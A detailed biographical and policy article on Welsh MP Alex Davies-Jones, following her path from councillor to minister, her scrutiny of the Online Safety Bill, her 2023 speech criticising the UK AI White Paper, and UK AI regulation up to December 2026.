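# Alex Davies-Jones: MP for Pontypridd, shadow tech minister and justice minister

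## From local councillor to Labour's front bench, 2012–2021

Alex Davies-Jones is a Welsh Labour politician who has represented Pontypridd, a former coal-mining seat north-west of Cardiff, in the House of Commons since December 2019. As of December 2026, she is a junior minister at the Ministry of Justice, responsible for victims, violence against women and girls, and international justice. According to her government biography, *Alex Davies-Jones MP*, she first became victims minister in July 2024, left in May 2026 and returned on 22 July. Before first becoming a minister, she spent four and a half years in opposition, where she worked on online safety and then AI.

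### Ministers, shadow ministers and the path of a bill

Davies-Jones is a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the third of the UK government's three main ranks of minister. Ministers at this rank look after part of a department's work and answer for it in Parliament. Above them are ministers of state, and then secretaries of state, who run departments and normally sit in the cabinet.

The official opposition, the largest party outside government, appoints its own MPs to shadow these ministers. A shadow minister speaks for the party on a subject, questions the minister responsible and leads the party's response to legislation. Shadow ministers have no department or civil servants, and nearly all of them receive no extra pay.

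Much of the work is on bills. After a formal first reading, MPs debate a bill's purpose at second reading and vote on whether it should go further. A small committee of MPs then works through the text clause by clause, sometimes after hearing witnesses. At report stage, the whole House considers the committee's version, and any MP can propose amendments. MPs then hold a last debate and vote on the finished version at third reading. The House of Lords follows a similar sequence, and once the two Houses agree on the wording, the bill receives Royal Assent and becomes an Act. Parts of an Act may not take effect until later.

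Opposition amendments usually fail because the government has more votes. The Conservatives won 365 of the 650 seats in December 2019, a majority of 80, so about forty of their MPs would have had to vote with a united opposition to defeat the government. Party whips work to prevent such rebellions, and committee seats are allocated according to party strength in the House. Shadow ministers propose amendments anyway, because the minister must explain the clause on the record when an amendment is debated, and because enough pressure can lead the government to introduce its own version later. It is therefore more useful to judge a shadow minister by whether the government's text changed, and who else was pushing for the change, than by how many amendments were defeated.

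### Work and council seats before 2019

Davies-Jones grew up in the constituency. In a statement to voters on the candidate website Who Can I Vote For?, she said she was born in Church Village. But the journalist Sebastian Whale wrote in *Alex Davies-Jones MP*, a magazine profile from early 2020, that she was born a few miles away in Tonyrefail, where she went to school.

She studied law and politics at Cardiff University, decided against a legal career and went into campaigning. From 2010 to 2011 she worked for the Electoral Reform Society, which wants to change how the UK elects MPs, and she helped the losing Yes side in the 2011 referendum on the alternative vote. She also worked briefly as a researcher for Owen Smith, then Pontypridd's MP, and for Mick Antoniw, a member of the Welsh Assembly (now the Senedd). She was a press officer for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors from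 2013 to 2015. Her last job before Parliament was at Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water, a not-for-profit water company, where she became community engagement manager. None of these jobs was in technology, and most involved explaining an organisation to the public.

In 2012, aged 23, Davies-Jones won a seat on Tonyrefail's community council, the lowest tier of local government in Wales. In May 2017 she became councillor for Tonyrefail West on Rhondda Cynon Taf council, which runs schools, social care and roads across the county borough.

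### The 2019 selection and result

Smith announced on 29 October 2019 that he would not stand again. He gave "political and personal reasons", as LabourList reported in *Alex Davies-Jones selected to replace Owen Smith in Pontypridd* (2019). Smith had unsuccessfully challenged Jeremy Corbyn for the Labour leadership in 2016, and Corbyn had sacked him from the front bench in 2018 for backing a second Brexit referendum.

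Davies-Jones told Whale that she took about a day to decide whether to apply, and that Andrew Morgan, leader of the Welsh Local Government Association, persuaded her to apply. Party members chose her on 5 November, a week after Smith's announcement and five weeks before polling day. Labour had held Pontypridd since 1922, and Smith's majority was 11,448.

She won on 12 December with 17,381 votes, or 44.5%, against 11,494 for the Conservative, Sam Trask. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, came third with 4,990. Her majority was 5,887, according to UK Parliament's official record, *General election for the constituency of Pontypridd on 12 December 2019*; some accounts incorrectly give 5,890. She became the first woman to represent the seat.

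Davies-Jones held Pontypridd in 2019, when Labour won 202 seats nationally, its fewest since 1935. The party's share of the vote fell by nearly eight points across the UK and by 10.9 points in Pontypridd, where its majority roughly halved. Labour lost 4,722 votes in the constituency, but the Conservatives gained only 839, while the Brexit Party, which had not existed in 2017, took 2,917. The constituency totals cannot separate the effects of a new candidate, an unpopular national leader and Brexit on her vote.

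### First speeches and the floods of February 2020

Davies-Jones made her maiden speech, her first in Parliament, on 15 January 2020. The main business that day, according to Hansard (2020), Parliament's official record, was a debate on the government's programme titled "A Green Industrial Revolution", and she spoke to that theme. In the published text, *A town built on iron and steel does not elect shrinking violets* (Davies-Jones, 2020), she complained about a lack of investment and did not mention online abuse or AI. She said the Royal Mint at Llantrisant employed nearly 1,000 people and made the country's coins, yet little of the money came back. She also criticised the lack of a Welsh section of the High Speed 2 railway, rail electrification, and support for tidal power in south Wales. She promised to tell "difficult truths" to her own front bench as well as the government's.

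They were not prominent in what she told Whale a few weeks later, either. She had joined the Women and Equalities Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines government policy, and wanted to build on the law against upskirting (photographing under someone's clothes without consent) by making catcalling in the street a crime too. Her dream job was in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. She said music, sport and culture attracted her to it, although the department was also preparing the government's online safety law at the time.

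By then, most of her work was responding to Storm Dennis. In mid-February the River Taff rose more than a metre above its previous record and flooded the centre of Pontypridd. Davies-Jones set up an online appeal with a target of £5,000, which raised more than £35,000 by her own account in LabourList's *My first 100 days as a Labour MP* (2020).

In the Commons she pressed two demands, the first about old coal workings. South Wales has many coal tips, hillside heaps of mining waste that can slide in heavy rain. On 24 February she asked the Environment Secretary, George Eustice, for an urgent review of former mining sites and the money to make them safe. Eustice began his reply by calling it a devolved matter, one for the Welsh Government, according to the Hansard text republished in Parallel Parliament's *Flooding* (2020). A Labour colleague later took up her question in the House, arguing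 that the Coal Industry Act 1994 made the UK government responsible for all former coal sites. The UK government was already involved, whatever its legal responsibility. In the week of her question, the Welsh Secretary, Simon Hart, met the First Minister of Wales and the Coal Authority to discuss tip safety, according to Senedd Research's *Storms Ciara and Dennis bring devastating floods to Wales* (2020).

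Her second demand was for relief money. Parallel Parliament's *Flooding Debate* (2020) records her telling MPs on 4 March that the damage in Wales could reach at least £180 million and that the Welsh Government had made £10 million available to flooded households. The local figures she had given Whale, £150 million for private property and £30 million for the council, also total £180 million, so that estimate may have covered her county borough alone. She also called for a rethink of the Barnett formula, which adjusts the Welsh budget according to changes in spending in England and so takes no account of a disaster in Wales.

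Davies-Jones raised money and kept pressing ministers about the flooding, but there is little sign that she changed their position in those months. Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, said on 26 February that UK money would be "passported through" to Wales. Gerald Jones, the neighbouring Labour MP, took credit for securing the promise, but by mid-June he was complaining that the funds had still not come (*Gerald calls on the UK Government to provide Wales with promised flood relief funding*, 2020). Davies-Jones wrote that Johnson had twice tried to "fob me off".

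### Shadow minister for Northern Ireland

Keir Starmer, whom Davies-Jones had backed to succeed Corbyn, appointed her shadow minister for Northern Ireland on 26 February 2021. It was her first front-bench job. She worked under Louise Haigh, the shadow secretary of state, and faced Brandon Lewis, the Northern Ireland Secretary, and his deputies.

The first bill on which Davies-Jones took a leading part from second to third reading dealt with the government of Northern Ireland. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, unionists, who want to stay in the UK, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, share power in an Executive drawn from an elected Assembly. The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers, and the Executive cannot function fully without both. It collapsed in 2017 and was revived in January 2020 by a deal called *New Decade, New Approach*. The deal included changes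 that only Westminster could make, and the UK government brought them forward in the bill in 2021.

The bill's main change was to give the parties more time to appoint new ministers before the duty to call an election arose. It extended the limit from seven or fourteen days to as much as 24 weeks, with the existing ministers staying on as caretakers. It also tightened the rules on the petition of concern, which was meant to protect minorities but which Assembly members had come to use as a veto.

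Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill Debate* (2021) records that Davies-Jones supported the bill at its second reading on 22 June but criticised its timing. She asked why it would take effect two months after Royal Assent instead of immediately, when Northern Ireland was already in a political crisis.

In committee she concentrated on the bill's failure to spell out what caretaker ministers could do. She asked Lilah Howson-Smith, who had worked on the deal at the Northern Ireland Office, what law would stop them misusing their powers. Howson-Smith knew of no statutory limits. Sir Jonathan Stephens, another witness with experience of the negotiations, was more reassuring. He said that without a First Minister and deputy First Minister, ministers could not take significant, controversial or cross-cutting decisions, and that the courts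 had already enforced this rule. The court rulings give his answer weight, but they do not fully settle the problem, because Professor Jon Tonge had asked the same committee who would decide which decisions were insignificant. The Assembly's Speaker, Alex Maskey, also wanted more clarity about what would count as "sufficient representation" in a caretaker Executive. But when Davies-Jones asked him whether the bill should define cross-community confidence, he said it was not for his office to make specific proposals.

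At report stage in October, Davies-Jones and Haigh proposed two amendments. Davies-Jones told MPs that they wanted progress on a Bill of Rights for Northern Ireland and on a civic forum, an advisory body for unions, businesses and community groups. The Good Friday Agreement had promised both, but the forum had lapsed in 2002 and the Bill of Rights had never been enacted. Conor Burns, the minister replying, said that the government had deliberately kept the bill narrow because it put into law what the Northern Irish parties had agreed, and the government should not add its own ideas. That is a reasonable defence of leaving the power-sharing rules alone, but it is weaker against a Bill of Rights, which was a commitment from 1998 and, as Davies-Jones pointed out, a matter for Westminster.

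The government did not give way, and at third reading she told the House that ministers had not taken Labour's concerns on board. MPs passed the bill without a vote. She also called it a disgrace that an Irish language Act, due by the end of the month, had not appeared. Lewis replied that the 2020 deal contained a wider "cultural package" and no such Act, and suggested that she do some research, in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill*. Lewis was right about the wording, but she had a point about the delay, because Parliament did not pass the language legislation until December 2022. Her warning about the main bill's timing also proved correct when the First Minister, Paul Givan, resigned in February 2022, days before it became law.

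Her first question in the post, on 3 March 2021, was about the Northern Ireland protocol, the part of the Brexit settlement that kept the region under many EU rules on goods. She wanted businesses and civic groups to have a formal say in how the protocol worked, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2021). Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Debates between Robin Walker and Alex Davies-Jones* records that in July she called for a robust inquiry into the mother and baby homes, which more than 14,000 women had passed through.

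She sided with the government on abortion. Parliament had voted in 2019 to give women in Northern Ireland access to local abortion services, but nineteen months later the devolved authorities had not commissioned them. On 25 March 2021 she promised Labour's full support for regulations that would let Lewis step in, and asked for a deadline. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2021) shows that she was still asking for one on 27 October, when Burns referred her to Lewis.

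On 21 April 2021, after unrest in Belfast, Davies-Jones told the Commons that anonymous social media accounts were luring young people to the interfaces, the boundaries between unionist and nationalist districts. She asked Lewis to make clear that companies such as Facebook had a responsibility to stop people using their platforms in this way. Lewis agreed and said the government was working on it with the companies. On 4 December, Starmer moved her to the technology brief.

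## Leading Labour's scrutiny of the Online Safety Bill, 2021–2023

Davies-Jones became shadow minister for tech, gambling and the digital economy in Lucy Powell's team, which shadowed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The main legislation in her brief was the Online Safety Bill. Ten days after she started, a committee of MPs and peers chaired by the Conservative Damian Collins reported on the government's draft. Ministers introduced the Bill on 17 March 2022.

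### How the Bill worked

The Bill covered search engines and "user-to-user services", meaning sites and apps where people can see what others post. Each company had to assess the risk of illegal content on its service and then take proportionate steps to reduce it. The strictest duties applied to a list of "priority" offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, harassment and stalking. If children were likely to use a service, the company also had to protect them from some legal material, such as pornography.

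Some services had further duties, depending on their category. Category 1 covered the user-to-user services with the greatest reach, Category 2A search engines, and Category 2B other large user-to-user services. Ministers would set the thresholds later. Only Category 1 services had duties about content that was legal but harmful to adults.

Ofcom would write codes of practice, and a company that followed them would count as complying with the law. Ofcom could fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. Senior managers risked prosecution only if their company failed to give Ofcom information.

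### Second reading and committee, April to June 2022

Davies-Jones closed the second reading debate for Labour on 19 April 2022. Her party supported the Bill's principles, including the choice of Ofcom as regulator, but she objected that it left too much for ministers to decide later. According to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), she asked the government to specify in the Bill which legal content counted as harmful. She wanted misogyny on that list and violence against women and girls named in the text. The definition of online violence she read out included deepfake pornography, which she later dealt with as a minister.

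She also criticised the categories as "rather arbitrary" because they depended on a platform's size rather than the harm it did. She cited 4chan and BitChute, small sites with many users intent on spreading extreme material. Hodge gave another example in a speech in December 2022, saying that the man who murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, had used the small forum 8chan to plan his attack.

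Davies-Jones put the point to Ofcom when the Bill's committee took evidence on 24 May. Ofcom official Richard Wronka doubted that the regulator could run categories based purely on risk, given the number of services involved (perhaps 25,000). She then asked what would happen if a small platform grew quickly while spreading harmful content. Wronka replied that the duties on illegal content and children would apply to it from the start, and that its category really decided only whether the adult "legal but harmful" duties applied. This narrows her complaint a good deal, because the size rule did not exempt 4chan from the law, only from duties about lawful abuse of adults.

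Ofcom partly agreed with her other main concern, that the Bill let the Secretary of State direct Ofcom to change a draft code for reasons of public policy. Kevin Bakhurst, Wronka's colleague, told her that such a power was appropriate for national security and terrorism but that Ofcom had concerns about its wider use. In *The Government must start listening to concerns on Online Safety Bill*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact called separate ministerial powers over misinformation a threat to Ofcom's independence.

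In June the committee went through 194 clauses in about 26 hours. Davies-Jones and Barbara Keeley led for Labour. In *What's next?*, a review for the foundation Carnegie UK, Woods, Perrin and colleagues (2022) described the government's strategy as accepting no opposition amendments. Chris Philp, the minister, was sympathetic in debate but conceded nothing. According to Parallel Parliament's *51 Alex Davies-Jones debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture, Media*, Labour's defeated proposals would have brought small, high-harm platforms into the stricter category, made companies publish their risk assessments, held senior managers liable for routine failures and named violence against women and girls as a harm.

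### New Clause 3, July 2022

When the Bill returned to the whole House on 12 July, Davies-Jones moved New Clause 3. It would have applied the rules on priority illegal content to anything that "constitutes, encourages or promotes" violence against women and girls. Companies would have had to assess the risk of such content and design their services to stop people encountering it. The clause relied on Article 3 of the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, for a definition.

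Collins, who had become minister only days before, answered that every priority offence in the Bill came from an existing UK law with a clear criminal threshold. The Labour MP Anna McMorrin objected that the Convention supplied a definition. Collins was right about the drafting, because the Convention's definition is not a criminal offence. Article 3 covers acts likely to cause psychological or economic harm, and a moderator would have had to decide whether a lawful post "promoted" them.

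Collins's reply did not fully address Davies-Jones's broader argument that women receive a disproportionate share of online abuse, and that a list of separate offences gives companies no reason to look at how the different forms of abuse are connected. She also wanted a code of practice on the subject. The Conservative Maria Miller pointed out that Ofcom would already be able to issue one, and suggested asking for an assurance that it would (Parallel Parliament, 2022). That would have avoided Collins's objection, because a code can explain how to meet existing duties without making anything new illegal. Davies-Jones pressed her clause to a vote anyway and lost by 292 to 226 (Hansard, 2022).

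### The votes of 5 December 2022

The second day of report stage did not take place until 5 December. By then, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss had both resigned as Prime Minister, and Rishi Sunak's ministers had decided to rewrite part of the Bill.

Davies-Jones spoke mainly in support of Margaret Hodge's New Clause 17, which would have made directors personally liable when their companies broke any enforceable duty. She called fines "a drop in the ocean" to men like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. David Davis, a Conservative, replied that Google's turnover was $69 billion and that a tenth of it was hardly a drop. He understated his case, because $69 billion was roughly the revenue of Google's parent company for a single quarter.

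Her argument was stronger when she compared the Bill with financial services and health and safety law, where individuals can be held responsible for serious failures. Jeremy Wright, a former Conservative Culture Secretary, saw difficulties in the clause but agreed it was odd that, under the Bill, a director who was completely honest with Ofcom about wrongdoing would face no personal liability for it. Davis asked how a court would establish one person's guilt when an algorithm had made the decision (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Hodge said investigators would have to prove it, as with any other crime.

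MPs rejected the clause on director liability by 311 votes to 238. They also rejected New Clause 16, Davis's proposal for an offence of encouraging self-harm, by 308 to 242, and a new body to speak for children online by 312 to 240. These totals come from the Labour MP Valerie Vaz (2022). TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2022), which lists votes by name, has one fewer vote in favour of the self-harm clause, and its list for director liability is also one vote short. Davies-Jones voted for the self-harm clause, as did three Conservatives. TheyWorkForYou lists no Conservative votes for director liability.

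The defeat in the self-harm vote was less serious because ministers had already promised an offence of their own. Davies-Jones welcomed that promise in her speech and described it as Labour policy.

She was angrier about the government's decision to drop a new harmful communications offence designed by the Law Commission, the official law reform body. She told MPs that hoax bomb threats, pile-ons and advice to drink bleach would now spread "without any consequence". This was an overstatement, because bomb hoaxes were already a crime and the Bill kept a new offence of knowingly sending false and harmful messages. The amendments in Parallel Parliament's *All 19 Parliamentary debates in the Commons on 5th Dec 2022* (2022) show that the government also decided to keep parts of the older communications laws it had planned to repeal. Pile-ons were her best example, since each message in one may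 be lawful.

### The dispute over "legal but harmful"

The biggest change that autumn was the removal of the adult duties. Under the original Bill, a Category 1 company had to assess the risk to adults from several kinds of legal content. In July 2022 ministers published a provisional list that included abuse and harassment, the promotion of self-harm or eating disorders, and demonstrably false health claims. The company also had to say in its terms of service how it would treat each kind and apply those terms consistently. It could remove the content, restrict it, stop recommending it or leave it alone. A government amendment in July made the last option explicit.

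Michelle Donelan, the Culture Secretary, replaced these duties at the end of November with what the government called a triple shield. Companies would have to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service, and give adults tools to filter out some legal material. The duties to protect children from legal content stayed.

Donelan argued that the old version created a category of speech between legal and illegal, which companies or a future government could use to censor legitimate views. Davis had set out the fuller case in July, when he called the Bill potentially "the biggest accidental curtailment of free speech in modern history". He argued that companies facing huge fines would remove doubtful posts to be safe, without being ordered to, and that outside groups would press them to tighten their rules once they had to publish them. He noted that the government's own impact assessment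 showed it expected more content moderation and treated a fall in legal but harmful content as a measure of success. A platform had once taken down his speech against vaccine passports for 24 hours, before any such law existed. Index on Censorship ran a campaign called "Legal to Say, Legal to Type" on the principle that people should be free to write online what they may lawfully print (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group also campaigned against the adult duties.

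Collins, still the minister in July, had answered that nothing in the Bill made legal speech illegal online. Ofcom's Wronka had similarly described the adult duties to Davies-Jones as a measure for transparency and accountability. In the autumn the government argued that the duties were dangerous, after presenting them as mild over the summer.

Davies-Jones wanted the "legal but harmful" provisions for adults restored. When the government sent parts of the Bill back to committee, she said on 13 December that it should have kept them (Hansard, *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)*, 2022). She objected that the filters put the burden on users, who would have to find and switch on their own protection while platforms went on promoting the material to everyone else. She also criticised the Bill for focusing on content rather than the design of platforms and their algorithms. This criticism is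 in some tension with her support for the adult duties, which were themselves organised around types of content.

On 5 December, MPs argued over the case of Kanye West, the American rapper who had just praised Hitler in an interview and posted a swastika inside a Star of David on Twitter. In her speech, Davies-Jones called this "exactly the type" of content that the government's changes would allow to spread, and said that West had 30 million followers.

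Praising Hitler is not in itself a crime in Britain, although abusive material likely to stir up racial hatred can be. If West's posts were lawful, the original Bill would have required Twitter to assess the risk from such abuse, publish a policy and follow it, but that policy could have allowed the posts to stay up. Under the triple shield, Twitter must enforce its existing rules and offer adults a filter for racist abuse. Twitter had suspended West under its own rules three days before the debate, when neither version of the law was in force.

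Her example therefore does not show that the old duties would have kept such posts offline, but they would have made Twitter assess the danger and say openly if it allowed them. Musk had bought the company that October and could rewrite its rules. If he deleted the rule against racist abuse, the triple shield would leave nothing to enforce. The filter would also hide West's posts only from Jewish users who switched it on. West's followers would still see them, and Christian Wakeford, the Labour MP who raised the case, was worried about attacks on Jews in the street.

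The free-speech argument isn't strong in West's case either, since Twitter didn't need a law to suspend him. It is much stronger for Davis's speech on vaccine passports, which an automated search for false health claims might easily catch. On balance, ministers had a fair reason to drop a duty that encouraged companies to police vaguely defined speech, but they could have dropped it and still kept the risk assessments for adults.

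In January 2023 the opposition tried again to shift the burden onto adults who didn't want the filters. Kirsty Blackman of the SNP proposed an amendment, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2023), to have the filters "in operation by default", so that these adults would have to turn them off. MPs defeated it by 316 to 237, according to Vaz's *Online Safety Bill Remaining Stages*.

### Her demands and the Act

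The Bill passed its third reading in the Commons on 17 January 2023 and became law on 26 October, after Davies-Jones had moved to another brief. Parliament never restored the adult duties, but the House of Lords improved the filters. The largest platforms must assess how likely adults are to meet the material in question, and must ask registered users at the earliest opportunity whether they want the filters on. The filters still don't have to be on by default. These duties were not yet in force at the end of 2025, three years after the argument about them, because Ofcom had not published its register of the platforms they would cover.

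Davies-Jones soon got part of what she wanted on directors. Six weeks after every Conservative present had voted against or abstained on Hodge's clause, a group of Conservative backbenchers backed one of their own. It proposed prison sentences of up to two years for managers who failed in their duties to children, as SCL's *Online Safety Bill passes third reading in House of Commons* (2023) describes. Facing defeat, the government gave way. The media research firm Enders Analysis, in *Online Safety Bill* (2023), called the idea "practically unworkable" and at odds with the rest of the regime. The Act contains a narrow version, under which a manager can be guilty of an offence only if the company has ignored a formal Ofcom decision about protecting children and the manager was complicit in that failure or caused it through neglect. Labour had made the argument for months but needed Conservative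 votes to change the text. The promised offence of encouraging serious self-harm also became law.

The Act dropped "public policy" as a ground for ministers to direct Ofcom to change a code. The Secretary of State now needs exceptional reasons connected with national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. This was close to what Bakhurst had asked for, though wider than security alone. Labour has been more relaxed about such powers in office. In March 2026 its ministers won a Lords vote, by 83 to 64, on a new clause creating a power to amend the Act, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

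The size categories are a more awkward case for her party. The government first offered a list of platforms approaching the Category 1 threshold, which addressed her question about fast-growing sites. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting)* (2022) records Labour's support for the list. Peers then went further, backing an amendment from Nicky Morgan, a Conservative former Culture Secretary, that let ministers put a small platform in Category 1 because of its features alone. But when a Labour government wrote the thresholds in December 2024, it followed Ofcom's advice and kept a minimum of seven million UK users. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) records that the Commons approved the thresholds by 320 votes to 178 in February 2025, when Davies-Jones was a minister in that government. As Wronka had told her, small sites still have to deal with illegal content. Those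 duties took effect in March 2025, and in October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information.

Her demand on women and girls made the most progress, though not in the form she had proposed. By late 2022 the government had promised to add controlling or coercive behaviour to the priority offences and to make Ofcom consult the Victims' Commissioner and the Domestic Abuse Commissioner on its codes, according to Carnegie UK's *Violence Against Women and Girls*. Carnegie and several women's and children's charities wanted a full code of practice and had drafted one. Morgan argued for it in the Lords, and in July 2023 ministers agreed to a compromise, now section 54 of the Act, which requires Ofcom to publish guidance on content and activity that disproportionately affects women and girls.

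Ofcom consulted on a draft in February 2025 and published the final version, *A safer life online for women and girls*, that November. It covers misogynistic abuse and sexual violence, coordinated pile-ons, stalking and coercive control, and image-based sexual abuse. Some of its steps repeat what the codes already require, while others are good practice, such as asking people to reconsider before they post abuse, limiting how fast accounts can post during a pile-on, and refusing to pay creators for misogynistic videos. Several of these good-practice steps address abuse that no single offence captures, and the need to tackle such abuse had been the best part of her argument for New Clause 3. But a company that ignores them does not break the law, and Ofcom can only publicise its failure to act.

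## Her position on AI regulation and the move to domestic violence policy, 2023–2024

Davies-Jones's brief also covered AI, which had become a political subject in its own right by the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Conservative government set out its policy on AI in a White Paper on 29 March. On 29 June, with the Online Safety Bill still in the House of Lords, Davies-Jones closed a Commons debate on AI for the opposition and spent much of her nine-minute speech attacking the White Paper.

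### The AI White Paper

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out the UK government's plan to regulate AI without a new regulator and, at least at first, without a new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress", meaning that people can challenge an AI decision and have a wrong one corrected. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to take account of them later, unless the system worked without one. Officials in central government would look for new risks and for gaps between regulators.

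Michelle Donelan, by then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave two main reasons in her foreword: legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses, and the danger of an AI system depends on what people use it for. A foundation model, a large model that companies can adapt to many purposes, might summarise an article for one user and give medical advice to another, where a mistake could do far more harm. The government therefore wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It accepted that AI crosses the boundaries between regulators' remits, and that businesses had complained about the resulting uncertainty.

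### The speech of 29 June 2023

Like most of the speakers that afternoon, Davies-Jones was optimistic about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Davies-Jones, 2023), the published text of her speech, she said AI contributed about £3.7 billion to the UK economy and looked forward to its use in diagnosing patients and speeding up welfare claims. But she disagreed with the government's plan for regulating it.

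She complained that the plan gave public bodies no new duty to be open about their use of AI, a point she credited to Dawn Butler, another Labour MP. She was right, because although transparency was one of the five principles, public bodies had no legal duty to follow it. The omission matters because someone refused a benefit can hardly challenge an algorithm's part in the decision without knowing that one was used.

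She also wanted AI tools to meet standards of accuracy and non-discrimination, with a route to redress when they went wrong. Fairness and redress were already among the government's principles, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to make them mandatory. According to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2023), Matt Warman, the Conservative who had opened the debate, described warehouses that record their workers' temperature and movements, from which an employer might infer that someone is pregnant. Discriminating against a worker for being pregnant is already illegal, and Warman did not think the law should also ban collecting the data. But a worker can use that protection only if she finds out what her employer inferred. A disclosure duty confined to public bodies would not have helped workers in most warehouses, which are private.

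Davies-Jones said the government's "test and learn" approach amounted to "hurt first, fix later". John Nicolson of the SNP had just made a similar objection, that the White Paper treated the public as guinea pigs. Her criticism was a little unfair, because equality law and other existing rules stayed in force in the meantime. It is fairer where no regulator is clearly responsible, because a gap in regulation may go unnoticed until someone is harmed.

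Her claim that the White Paper was already out of date was weaker. As evidence she quoted Donelan's hope that NHS staff would save lives with technologies "unimaginable just a few decades ago", which has little to do with whether the rules were right. She made a stronger case against consultations and road maps that would take up to two years, asking the minister to imagine how far the technology would advance in that time.

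Davies-Jones came closest to proposing an AI law when she spoke about foundation models. She said that AI systems "are not built from nothing" and asked what assessment the minister had made of regulating the models now. She did not spell out the argument for doing so, but it is a serious one. If hundreds of products rest on the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of them, and a regulator that deals with one product in one sector may be unable to make the developer fix it. Rules for the model would address the flaw at its source. Donelan made the opposing point that the risks of a foundation model vary hugely with its use, so rules for the model may burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones. The two approaches are compatible, since a government could regulate a few very capable models directly and leave the rest to sector regulators.

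Davies-Jones addressed the gravest risks of AI in one sentence, saying that Labour recognised concerns "from the immediate to the existential", which needed careful handling. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Davies-Jones did not say how likely she thought extinction was or what a government should do about the risk.

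She spent much more time on work and access to technology. She argued that jobs should not simply pass to "tech giants" without thoughtful regulation, but did not say what that regulation would require of an employer. Darren Jones, the Labour chair of the Business and Trade Committee, had been more specific about the problem, warning that universal credit would fall far short of covering the mortgages or rents of middle-income workers who lost their jobs, and that most people could not give up work to retrain. He wanted the state to prepare its welfare and training systems for this, and said that the state's role was not about regulation.

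She proposed a new national body to oversee skills. She said two-thirds of employers were struggling to recruit people with digital skills, and that the industry needed designers as well as mathematicians. She also complained that slow broadband had left her home town decades behind, and that ministers had dropped strong media literacy provisions from the Online Safety Bill. These complaints were reasonable, but they were about who would benefit from AI rather than how to make AI systems safer.

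Davies-Jones said that other countries were "light years ahead" and that in Israel, for example, police, fire and other emergency services came as "a package deal" thanks to AI. She then, confusingly, attributed this to having different phone numbers for separate services, and did not explain what the AI did.

### The minister's reply

Paul Scully, the junior technology minister, spoke next. He began his reply, also published as *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023), by saying that the debate had been thoughtful until Davies-Jones's "word soup". He said that the White Paper's flexibility kept it up to date and would let regulators manage unforeseen risks. He added that the government had consulted more than 130 organisations and that industry supported its plans. He also cited £2.5 billion of public investment since 2014 and the global AI safety summit that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak,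 would host in the autumn.

The point about flexibility is a good answer to the charge that the White Paper was out of date, because a principle such as fairness does not need rewriting whenever a company releases a new model. It does not address her objection that nobody had to follow the principles. Industry support is not conclusive either, since businesses have an obvious reason to prefer guidance to law. Scully did not answer her question about foundation models or say whether public bodies should have to disclose their use of AI.

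Davies-Jones had accused the government of failing "to cover the basics", but Labour had not yet covered them on AI law either. She did not say which foundation models should be regulated, what their developers would have to do, who would enforce the rules or what the penalties would be. An opposition spokesperson a year or more from an election has little reason to commit the party to such details. Her one definite proposal was the skills body. She had promised that it would serve all the nations of the UK, but after winning power Labour set up Skills England.

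### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour became more definite about AI regulation after she left the tech brief. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, said that Labour would bring in a statutory code and require AI companies by law to share their testing data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. The party's manifesto for that summer's election, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes.

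This answered the question Davies-Jones had put to Scully and made clear which models Labour had in mind. It was much narrower than her speech, because it would not cover a council's use of an ordinary algorithm. The promise reappeared in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, but Bird & Bird noted that neither the speech nor the briefing notes indicated what the law would contain.

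By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs with a Labour majority, found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, the most capable models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests these models, depends on companies' cooperation. Developers do not have to give it access before release or report serious incidents, and the government has no power to halt a dangerous release. The committee called for targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

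Ministers have instead put international agreement ahead of any dedicated UK law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in 2026, wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned in a BBC interview in December that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

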